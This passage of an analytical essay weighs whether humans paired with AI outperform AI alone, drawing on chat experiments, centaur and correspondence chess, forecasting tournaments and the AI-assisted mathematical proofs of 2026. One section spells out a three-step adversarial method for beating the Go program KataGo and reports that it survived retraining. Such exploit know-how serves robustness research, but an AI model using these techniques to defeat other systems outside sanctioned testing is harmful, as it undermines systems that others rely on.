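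Chang and colleagues reached a different conclusion from much of the same data, because the AI's score when working alone depends on how it is prompted. When GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter, it got only about half of the high-school and college mathematics questions right. When it could write freely, it did well and beat the people working with it on all three sets of mathematics questions, so by that comparison there was no joint advantage in mathematics. Across all subjects, GPT-4o alone did better than the pairs on 57% of the questions and worse on 15%. Pairs working with Llama, a weaker model, did better than Llama alone on 44% of the questions and worse on 39%.

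Most of the loss with GPT-4o came from conversations in which it didn't give the person the correct answer, rather than from people rejecting good advice. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o gave the person the correct answer in only 36% of them. In the others, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had rephrased the question and left out something important. A count of good and bad overrides would miss this problem, because the person made the AI's answer worse before there was any advice to judge.

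Questions can also improve the AI's answers. Chang and colleagues examined cases where a person and an AI together were right, although the AI alone almost never was. In nearly half of these cases, the AI gave the correct answer during the conversation.

Riedl and Weidmann offer some evidence that this is more than luck. They estimated that, on questions both the person and the AI would probably get wrong alone, the pairs did 4.6 points better than the more accurate partner (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1). People who were particularly good at working with AI did 7 points better than a perfect judge who picked the right answer whenever either partner had it (0.2 to 13.5). That would mean they found answers neither partner would have given alone.

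Among these experiments, this comes closest to the joint discovery people hope for, but the evidence is fragile. The second interval nearly reaches zero, and both estimates come from a statistical model rather than a direct count. They also depend on which questions count as too hard for the AI, and a question that GPT-4o gets wrong in one format may be easy for it in another.

Conversation with the AI may be important. Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and explanation but couldn't reply. These person-AI pairs did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. In the chatbot data, people who were better at working out what the AI knew and what it needed to be told got more from it, though they were no better at answering questions alone.

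### How old is the AI?

None of these experiments tested the strongest AI of late 2026. Those in the 2024 analysis appeared before mid-2023, and many used programs that could only classify a picture or a text. The Procter & Gamble experiment and ChatBench both used GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024 and was two and a half years old by December 2026. GPT-5-mini was 16 months old by then and had never been OpenAI's strongest model. In the automated part of their study, Baek and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, all fast, cheap models from the second half of 2025.

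The difference in ability is larger than these dates may suggest. GPT-5-mini correctly answered 19% of the questions that Xu and colleagues took from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to (a later section covers these proofs). The medical evidence has a different weakness because most of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues counted used a simulated AI.

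Newer models might change the results in either direction. They make fewer mistakes, which leaves less for a person to correct. They may also be better at detecting that a question lacks a crucial detail and prompting the user for it, which would prevent much of the loss that Chang and colleagues found. If that were the only improvement, people working with AI would score closer to the AI alone but not above it.

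## Does the joint advantage last as machines improve?

An experiment can only test people with the AI available at the time. Chess, Go and forecasting have longer records, which cover the years before and after machines matched the best people. They also have clear scores, so we can see what happened to the human contribution over that period.

### Centaurs in chess

In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world chess champion that year, played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. The next year he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a PC running a chess program. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but with them they tied 3–3. Kasparov explained in the *New York Review of Books* in 2010 that the computers caught both players' tactical blunders, so he lost his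 advantage in calculation.

Six games are not much evidence, but they suggest that the computer helped the weaker player more. They can't show a joint advantage, because no computer played alone. The later León events can't show one either, for the same reason, although the web history *The Rise and Fall* says they proved that people and computers could together play at a level neither could reach alone.

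A 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the website Playchess.com did include computers on their own. Anyone could enter, with any mix of people and machines. Teams of people and computers beat even the strongest computers, and a strong player with a fairly weak laptop beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but the winners were two American amateurs using three computers. Kasparov thought they were better at directing their machines to examine positions deeply. He concluded that weak players with computers and a good process can beat a strong computer alone, and even strong players with computers and a worse process.

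The competitors didn't have equal computing power, so the third computer may have helped as well as the process. But a study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, cited in Shoresh and Loewenstein's *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), gives Kasparov's explanation some further support. It found no relation between how well people did in ordinary tournaments and how well the same people did in freestyle ones.

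According to Shoresh and Loewenstein, centaurs consistently won the eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, although chess programs were already stronger than any human. People could therefore still improve on a computer's chess about a decade after Deep Blue beat the world champion. Results from that period can't show that centaurs still beat computers now, though people often say they do.

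### When nearly every game is a draw

Correspondence chess has a more recent record. Players have days to think about each move, and the rules allow them to use chess programs, called engines. Before engines were useful, the best players won by wide margins. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* gives the example of Hans Berliner, who won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field.

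The final of the 32nd championship ran from June 2020 to October 2022. According to the forum post *32nd iccf wc statistics*, 119 of its 136 games were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17. Without that player's games, 116 of 120 were draws, or 97%. Jon Edwards won the title on a tie-break with 2 wins and 14 draws. In the next final, the first 55 games to finish were all draws, as a contributor to the thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) noted. Another contributor expected at most one win, which would happen because the opponent miscopied the engine's move.

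In the forum thread *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* (2021), one contributor put the draw rate among the strongest players above 95%, based on more than 14,000 games. But another saw no upward trend in the draw rate among players rated below about 1800, possibly because many of them don't use engines.

If a good human partner still made a large difference to an engine's play, we would expect the best partners to beat the others fairly often. Edwards has said that he made his own long-term plans and used computers to check them. That may well be true, but such plans now seldom win games at this level.

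The draws suggest that the difference between engines alone and people with engines would be small, but they don't show that the two would do equally well, because every entrant is a person. Suppose an engine entered alone, drew 97% of its games and lost the other 3%. Its human opponents, using their own engines, would score 51.5% against it, where 50% is an even result.

The joint advantage may also disappear because chess leaves little room for improvement. If the game is a draw when both sides play well, no partner, human or machine, can add much to an engine that never loses, even if people still have good ideas about chess. The organisers seem to agree, since they are changing the game to get more decisive results. A contributor to the thread *ICCF tries to value draws* describes a new tournament with prescribed openings, without which all the games would be draws. Readers commenting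 on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) debate another system on trial, which gives three points to a player who is ahead in material when the game is drawn and one point to the opponent.

### A human-like partner for a stronger engine

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested what happens to a pair when one partner gets stronger. Maia, a program that learned to imitate people from their games, played in place of a human, at the level of a strong amateur. Its partner was Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. When the two programs picked different moves, a "manager" chose between them.

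The pair played 1,000 games against a third program, Stockfish. A win counted as 1 and a draw as ½. With Maia and Leela about equally strong, the average scores were:

| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Pair, with a chess engine as manager (best version) | 0.50 |
| Pair, with a manager trained on game results | 0.54 |
| Pair, with an "oracle" as manager | 0.80 |
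| The strongest managing engine, playing alone | 0.94 |

The manager trained on game results was given only the position, not the two suggested moves, and learned from the outcomes which partner to rely on in each kind of position. It still did better than a manager that was very good at chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that a strong engine picks moves that would be good if it played the rest of the game itself, but its weaker team may not be able to follow them up. This fits Kasparov's view that managing computers is a separate skill from chess. But the trained manager had learned to take account of pieces under attack, so some knowledge of the game probably helps.

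The last row of the table shows why the choice of baseline matters. With an engine as manager, the pair beat both its members, but the strongest of these managing engines would have scored almost twice as much by ignoring both members and playing its own moves.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, and strengthened the opponent to match. Both practical managers still produced a joint advantage with the first version, but neither did with the other two. The oracle produced one with all three, though it rarely chose Maia's move. This suggests that the weaker partner had a few very valuable moves to offer and that they were hard to find, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic about doctors.

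The oracle's score isn't a good measure of what people could add, because the oracle chose moves by simulating the rest of the game against an exact copy of the opponent, which no real player can do. A player with that much foresight would benefit from choosing between almost any two different moves, even if both came from machines.

### A hole in a superhuman Go program

In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo is a program that normally beats top professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program whose only purpose was to find a way to beat it. The method it found works like this:

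1. Build a small group of stones and let KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring from outside.
3. Capture the ring, which KataGo doesn't defend until it is too late.

A person can learn to do this. In 2023 a Go expert on the research team beat KataGo while it was examining 100,000 positions per move, and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. The expert needed a machine to find the method, but that machine could carry it out without human help, so these wins aren't a joint advantage.

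They do show that average strength can hide a serious weakness. KataGo learned mostly from games against itself. If a certain kind of ring decides one such game in 100,000, misjudging it barely affects the program's average results, so training does little to correct the mistake. An opponent who knows about the ring can create it in every game. Go players and programs also can't all be ranked on a single scale of strength. Shoresh and Loewenstein point out that ordinary human players easily beat the program that beat KataGo.

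This suggests that a weaker partner could still help. A Go player of modest skill who knew about the rings could watch KataGo's games and step in when one appeared, like the observer in Meehl's broken-leg example. But the player would have to know about this weakness beforehand, and a simple program that looked for rings might do just as well.

KataGo's developer tried to fix this weakness by adding games of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack still won 65% of games against the December 2023 program. The developer added more examples, but another version of the attack, with a bigger ring, won 56% against the May 2024 program when it examined about 65,000 positions per move. These win rates were lower than against the original KataGo, so the training probably helped, and finding the remaining weaknesses took newly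 trained attackers. Programs may have improved in the two and a half years since, but these results show that a known weakness can survive direct attempts to remove it.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Forecasting has a shorter record but better data on strong current AI. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

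100 × ln(q / p)

where q is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and p is the probability that the professionals gave to it. If the bots said 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score about −15. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these averages:

| Round | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
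| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between the professionals and the bots showed no sign of closing until it fell from 20 points to about 1 in roughly a year. In the spring round, described in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the 95% confidence interval ran from a professional lead of almost 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2. The summer gap of 0.26 is far too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.935), though this doesn't prove that the teams are equal. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. Individual professionals still held the top four places in the summer, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

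Other comparisons have similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) finds that AI has likely matched people with outstanding forecasting records, although the institute last collected those people's predictions in 2024. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026).

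### Would the two teams do better together?

Wilson's scores compare the professionals with the bots, but we can use them to work out roughly when combining the two teams would help. Suppose we average their probabilities. For any p and q,

ln((p + q) / 2) ≥ (ln p + ln q) / 2

and the two sides are equal only when p = q. The combined forecast therefore always scores at least as well as the midpoint between the two teams' scores, and it gets a bonus whenever they disagree. To beat the better team, the average bonus has to be larger than half the gap between the teams.

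In the summer of 2026, half the gap was 0.13 points. If one team says 70% and the other 60%, the bonus is about 0.3 points, so fairly small disagreements would be enough. Wilson reports that the scores varied a lot from question to question, which suggests that the teams disagreed by more than that. So a simple average would very probably have beaten both teams, though perhaps not by much. In the second quarter of 2025, half the gap was 10 points, and the bonus would be that large only if the teams typically disagreed by as much as 70% against 28%. An average that gave the professionals more weight could have beaten both teams despite a wider gap, but the gain would still have been harder to get.

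Combining forecasts is therefore especially useful when the professionals and the bots are about equally accurate. If the bots go on to lead by 20 points, the professionals' forecasts will be as hard to use in a combination as the bots' were in 2025.

Attempts to combine human and AI forecasts have had mixed results. Averaging one earlier AI system's forecasts with those of a human crowd gave more accurate forecasts than either alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than the consensus in busy prediction markets but still added information to it. In both cases, the combination helped even though the AI was less accurate than the crowd or market. However, market prices may already include the views of traders who use AI.

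*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, combining the best human expert's forecasts with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the model alone. Neither did any other human–AI pair. Only combining Gemini with a second AI model helped, and the gain was slight. The study combined the forecasts afterwards, so it doesn't rule out a gain from people and AI working together. In a small pilot with a real-money prediction market, most people either followed the AI or used it to confirm their first guess, but a minority reasoned with it and matched or beat the market.

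The inequality above also holds for two teams of bots, so professionals have to offer more useful disagreement than another AI would. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best five forecasts to average, choosing from five models. The best mix had two forecasts from one model and one from each of three others, rather than all five from the most accurate model. Adding bots isn't enough by itself, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12 in Wilson's summer data.

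People compare less favorably with AI once cost is counted. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes about forecasting, estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. He would presumably have us compare their contribution with that of thousands of dollars' worth of extra AI research on the same question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* maintains that the answer is superforecasters plus AI. The company has an interest in this claim because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but when people and AI are about equally accurate, the arithmetic does favor combining their forecasts.

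### How far games and forecasts predict other work

In all three fields, someone else has already defined the task and what counts as success. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result, and developers can test a forecasting bot on thousands of questions whose answers they know. Machines are likely to improve quickly under these conditions, and it is easy to notice when people no longer improve the results. A company that uses AI to plan its research may get one ambiguous result a year, so the AI could take longer to improve, and the company could take longer to discover that people have become unnecessary.

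The length of the mixed phase in one field is especially hard to predict from another. In chess, centaurs were still winning eleven years after Deep Blue's victory, whereas forecasting bots went from far behind the professionals to level with them in about a year. Forecasting is the more recent case and uses the same kind of AI as research and software, which gives some support to predictions that the mixed phase in those two fields will be short. But the forecasting record shows only how fast the bots caught up, not yet how long people remain useful after that.

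The ceiling in correspondence chess may not apply in every field. A chess player can't do better than win, and if neither side can win, a partner can't improve the result. Forecasting also has a limit, because some events are a matter of chance. But in mathematics or medicine, solving one problem usually opens up others, so a human contribution wouldn't disappear merely because the AI had become very good.

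The difficulty of knowing when to overrule a much stronger partner, by contrast, doesn't depend on the rules of chess. It should be at least as great in open-ended work, where the person may never find out who was right. Hidden weaknesses like KataGo's may also be more common there, since an AI doing research will meet situations its training didn't cover. But the Go researchers had a program that could search for weaknesses over a huge number of games, each with a clear result.

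Tournaments also don't test the ability to choose good questions. Alexander considers it an open question whether AI's success extends to less traditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Only one election result will happen, so nobody can score the forecasts for both. A person who realised that this was the question worth asking would have contributed something that none of the scores above measure.

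## What did people contribute to the mathematical proofs of 2026?

In 2026 AI systems helped settle several of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The amount of work people did varied widely. One person mostly typed encouragement, while another spent months guiding an AI system and chose which ideas to combine. None of these cases was a controlled experiment, but we can compare what people did in each and ask whether the result depended on it.

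### Results with almost no steering

In a square grid of 100 points with neighbours one unit apart, 180 pairs of points are exactly one unit apart. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked for the largest number of such pairs that n points can have. He conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 with a counterexample. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

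The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that he still thought no human should get credit for the solution. Similarly, in a fair comparison, an AI system working alone may read the published literature, as a mathematician working alone may, so earlier theorems don't count as a human partner's contribution.

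The next case concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function are the inputs at which it equals zero, and they determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros lie on a single vertical line. If this is true, the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x of a standard estimate. For example, there are 50,847,534 primes below a billion, and the estimate is about 1,700 too high.

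In a report from August 2026, Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it made progress on a related question, which is how many of the zeros can be proven to lie on the line. Over several decades, mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% do. Claude raised this minimum to 67.2% by combining two recent lines of research with a paper from 2000.

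Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks they helped, because Claude had been sceptical that it could make progress. But a very short program could send the same messages, so a properly designed test of AI alone would include them. Claude made the mathematical choices, including the choice of this question.

People did more once the result existed. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, mathematicians at Anthropic, checked Claude's paper and wrote a shorter note on the argument for experts. Two outside specialists also examined the paper. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the Riemann hypothesis. Even a proof for 100% of the zeros would not be enough, because a few exceptions among infinitely many would not change the percentage.

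On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers. According to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), there were 377 results, and most came from a single prompt. Williams writes of 706 significant results, but may be counting something different from Quanta. Somebody presumably chose the problems, although a program could work through a published list.

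### Months of guidance

Alpöge also worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis itself, and on 20 November he released a proof. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which extends the original to a family of related functions.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's announcement. Alpöge writes that, at his suggestion, he and Claude combined "two quite different ideas" from a simplified version of the problem. He then guided the work to a situation in the real problem that resembled the simplified one. From there, he writes, Claude took over much of the mathematics and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

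He gives one example of what Claude came up with. Mathematicians proved a counterpart of the hypothesis long ago for function fields, where functions play the role of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument for it uses an object that is zero several times over at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of theta lifts, a construction from modern number theory, with each link standing in for one repetition. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X links, which is a thousand links when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

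The timeline in the announcement runs from 6 October to 16 November and, according to Mowshowitz, starts with a result from OpenAI's release. Alpöge says he immediately recognised that one of OpenAI's arguments was related to Stepanov's. Part of his contribution may therefore have been to notice that a rival company's AI had produced something he could use. He also says that he has little mastery of some of the theory in the proof and may have built some strange and inefficient choices into it, which suggests that an expert's guidance can lengthen an AI system's work as well as shorten it.

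The evidence for this division of labour is mainly Alpöge's own account, which he wrote within days of finishing, while working for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic published detailed transcripts for the August result, so outsiders can see how little Sumner wrote. A similar record of the Riemann work would show which ideas came from Alpöge and how many of his suggestions Claude had to abandon.

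### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof without a conventional paper. It consisted of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after four checks:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
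2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reproduced this on their own computers and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent programs compared the theorem at the end of Alpöge's files with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. Every step is valid. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

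The proof is correct, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of it on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second checker found no error in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a much shorter version. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines and the compact one about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original's length. The shorter version passed the same kinds of check a day later.

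The checking was oversight, since it established that the proof was right without changing it. It took only about a day because the computer did nearly all of it. People's judgment was essential mainly in the first step. A computer can confirm that 17 million lines prove a formula, but a person has to judge whether that formula correctly states the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had settled that before the proof existed.

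### Did it take an expert?

Quanta writes that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent results from AI, "seems to have required the expertise of the human guiding it". Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of claims about AI, goes further in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, saying that as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found the proof alone. He points out that Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who also knows AI well, and that he worked with Claude for months instead of just asking it to solve the problem.

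If Alpöge's account is right, he and Claude produced the result jointly, because he chose which ideas to combine and that direction improved the result itself. It is much harder to know whether Claude needed his direction, because nobody ran the same work without him. Marcus argues that a human guide would have been unnecessary if artificial general intelligence had arrived, but Alpöge's involvement shows only that Claude had a guide, not that it needed one.

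Two other attempts on the hypothesis look a little like the missing arms, the AI alone and the person alone. The pair succeeded, but Claude's attempt in August, with a non-mathematician encouraging it, failed. An attempt without AI also appears to have failed. This was a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, which Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted on the same day as Alpöge's announcement, about a year earlier than planned. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated the draft into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

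That isn't a perfect example of joint advantage, because the three attempts aren't comparable. Each happened only once. Masullo and Alpöge are different mathematicians, and the pair could use OpenAI's October results, which did not exist in August. Anthropic may also have improved its internal models in the meantime.

The budgets also differed. Claude's August attempt produced 31 million tokens (words or parts of words), which would cost $1,550 at an assumed price of $50 per million, ignoring the cost of what it read. If Alpöge's six weeks were worth $50,000, the same money would have paid for 32 more attempts of that size. A matched comparison would also give Claude alone all the computing that it and Alpöge used together, which was probably far more than in August. The extra attempts might all have failed, but one failure in a day and a half is weak evidence about what Claude could have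 done with the larger budget.

A good choice of direction can be very valuable even if the AI could have succeeded without it. Suppose there were 50 equally promising approaches to a problem, only one could work, and each took the same amount of computing to explore. An expert who knew the right one would save the AI from exploring about 25 others on average. If computing were limited, that could easily decide whether the work succeeded. With enough computing to explore all 50, the AI would succeed without the expert. Nobody knows how many approaches looked equally promising for the Riemann hypothesis, or whether Claude would have thought of the right one at all.

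Confident statements about what AI could not have done also have a poor record in this field. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. Tao was guessing about people and AI together, so this isn't direct evidence about AI alone. It does show how far off an excellent judge can be about what will soon be possible. (A later section considers how an experiment could remove or replace the human's steps.)

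### Who chose the route to Navier–Stokes?

An earlier result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, led to an open dispute about whether people had steered the AI. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow governed by these equations always stays smooth or can "blow up", with some quantity such as its speed growing without limit in a finite time. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes how OpenAI's announcement on 8 September of an AI-generated solution set off a debate about who deserved the credit.

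The proof used a smooth external force on the fluid, an approach Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were also using this approach, built on their earlier work. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blow-up for several related equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

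In a post that day, Tao (2026) outlined the method. It adds small, rapid ripples to an existing flow. The slower motions amplify these ripples exponentially, until the ripples dominate and the next, finer set can begin. The ripples barely affect the slower motions, which makes the process easier to control. Tao added that the pair's arguments contained significant input from AI. The pair had spent weeks reworking the arguments into an acceptable form before outside events forced them to publish early.

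According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress during the previous week and adopted their method. He says that almost nobody else was working on this route, and that a model wouldn't find it within a few days from the problem alone. OpenAI presented the proof as the work of its AI. Buckmaster says the company showed him a prompt and told him that it had given its model only the problem statement. He also says that OpenAI told Alpöge there had been "very little human input", and that this turned out to be untrue.

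Both versions have some support. The official statement of the prize problem explicitly allows a smooth outside force, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their approach, so a model could have found the route without a hint. But the timing is striking if so few people were pursuing it. Córdoba himself told Scientific American that he and his colleague were "a little bit in shock". Both sides also have something at stake, since Alpöge works for OpenAI's main competitor. A full log of the prompts, including any from before the successful run, would be much better evidence than either account.

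The answer also affects how we should interpret the Riemann case. If someone at OpenAI gave the model a hint about the route, the proof benefited from a human choice of direction, even though the people who made that choice weren't working with the model. Alpöge describes making a similar choice for the Riemann hypothesis. If the model found the route alone, AI could already choose a successful approach to a Millennium problem in September, and it is harder to defend the claim that Claude needed an expert in November.

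On 20 November, the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up without any outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes their strategy. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao writes that experts had expected this to be one of the ways to prove the result. The hard part was therefore carrying out the plan, which Alpöge and Buckmaster did with heavy use of AI.

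Buckmaster called OpenAI's result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Teams of people and computers kept winning chess tournaments for about a decade after that match. If mathematics follows the same course, people could still improve on what AI does, at least for a while.

### Names on the papers

A paper's author list is a rough record of who did the work, and authorship practices have changed quickly. Quanta reports that OpenAI has listed no human authors on results posted since the unit-distance counterexample. The ten results it announced on 1 August, the hundreds of papers from 6 October and three more results from 26 October all have "OpenAI" as their author. Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, while Google DeepMind still names its researchers.

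The names on these papers reflect company policy as much as who did the work. An OpenAI spokesperson told Quanta that one paper had no names on it because it was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI". That could include people who suggested an approach. Conversely, a mathematician might sign a proof that came almost entirely from a model.

Public databases have similar limits. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) mentions that the online collection of Erdős's problems already contained dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. That number shows how common such proofs have become, but not how much people contributed, since a submission may follow one prompt or a month of conversation. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to Quanta. The true share is probably higher, and Johannes Schmitt, one of the mathematicians behind a declaration on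 AI in mathematics, says some authors don't disclose their use truthfully. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical papers, asks contributors how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand, but neither answer would show who had the main idea.

These records show a large increase in results for which nobody claims personal credit. In May a single AI counterexample was a milestone, and by October OpenAI was releasing hundreds of results, most of them produced from a single prompt each. The most famous result of the year still came from months of guided work. That does not establish that people are still needed for the hardest problems, because few mathematicians would spend months guiding an AI through a problem it can solve from one prompt. The guided results will therefore tend to be the hardest ones at any given time, whether or not guidance was necessary. To see how much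 people add, we would also need to know which problems AI failed to solve alone, how thorough those attempts were, and how often guided attempts failed.

The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, holds that credit and responsibility for mathematics should stay with people. Gowers disagrees about credit, at least for the unit-distance result. David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta that authorship has traditionally combined having the idea, writing the text, answering questions about it, and taking responsibility for mistakes. He says a language model cannot fill all of these roles.

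Alpöge and Claude divided the work on the Riemann proof in an unusual way. Alpöge chose the direction and is responsible for the claim, while Claude supplied mathematics that Alpöge has not fully mastered. Tao considers it an advantage that "in this case at least we have a human author", whom other mathematicians can ask for help in understanding the proof. Taking responsibility for a proof may be a good reason to be named as its author, but it is a different contribution from finding the proof.

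### Proofs that nobody has digested

Tao argues that finding proofs will soon no longer be the scarce part of mathematics. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarises his account of what has to happen to a piece of mathematics:

1. Someone generates a proof.
2. Others verify it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
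4. A journal publishes it.
5. Mathematicians work it into the body of knowledge that later generations learn, a stage Tao calls canonicalization.

AI is already strong at the first stage and improving quickly at the second, but the other stages still need sustained work by people. If proofs arrive faster than anyone can explain them, explanation becomes the bottleneck. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for "digestion", his word for the later stages. McBurnett quotes him as saying that a result should eventually get "its right proof rather than its first proof".

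Tao ranks the three results of 20 November by how readable their proofs are. The Euler proof is readable. The Navier–Stokes paper is technically readable and its strategy is clear, but it still needs a professional write-up. The Riemann proof came only as Lean code.

Verification no longer needs much human effort, even for very large proofs. In August, Anthropic had Claude translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. This took eleven days, and the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. But a verified Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof accompanying it is correct, because the two may differ. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one.

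Explaining proofs may not remain a human job either. Tao calls AI's record at it "decidedly mixed", but expects considerable improvement. He also worries that too much polish could make a proof easy to read but hard to learn from. McBurnett lists explanations that appeared within ten days of the Riemann announcement, including the shorter edition, a 73-page readable account and an interactive map of the proof. AI did much of the drafting, usually with a mathematician directing it. Nobody has compared these explanations with what AI would have written without direction, so it is unclear how much the mathematicians added, as it is for the proof itself.

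Tao's five stages begin once there is a claim to prove, and *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities* points out that this leaves out an earlier kind of creativity. In 1936, for example, Alan Turing noticed that a clerk following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object, which made his paper of that year possible. None of the 2026 cases tests that ability, because people had posed the Riemann, Navier–Stokes and unit-distance problems long before.

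### Is understanding part of the outcome?

Judged only by whether it produced a correct proof, the Riemann work was complete on 20 November, but many mathematicians would say that it had barely started. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that the purpose of academic mathematics is understanding, and that answers are useful but secondary. His practical reason is that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know next. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports a common view that proofs were only ever a proxy for understanding. He proposes that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit similar to what a new proof has traditionally earned.

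In a post on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers and scientists already simulate fluids well. He had hoped that people using AI would solve it in a way that prepared for further progress, whereas a solution mainly by AI might spoil the problem as a source of that progress.

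There is some evidence against that worry. Within ten days of the Riemann announcement, the company Axiom extended the method to further families of number systems, although its result still depends on three published theorems that Axiom has not formalised. Progress can apparently continue before most mathematicians understand the first proof, but one quick extension doesn't show that it can continue for long, or that people would know which extensions to ask for.

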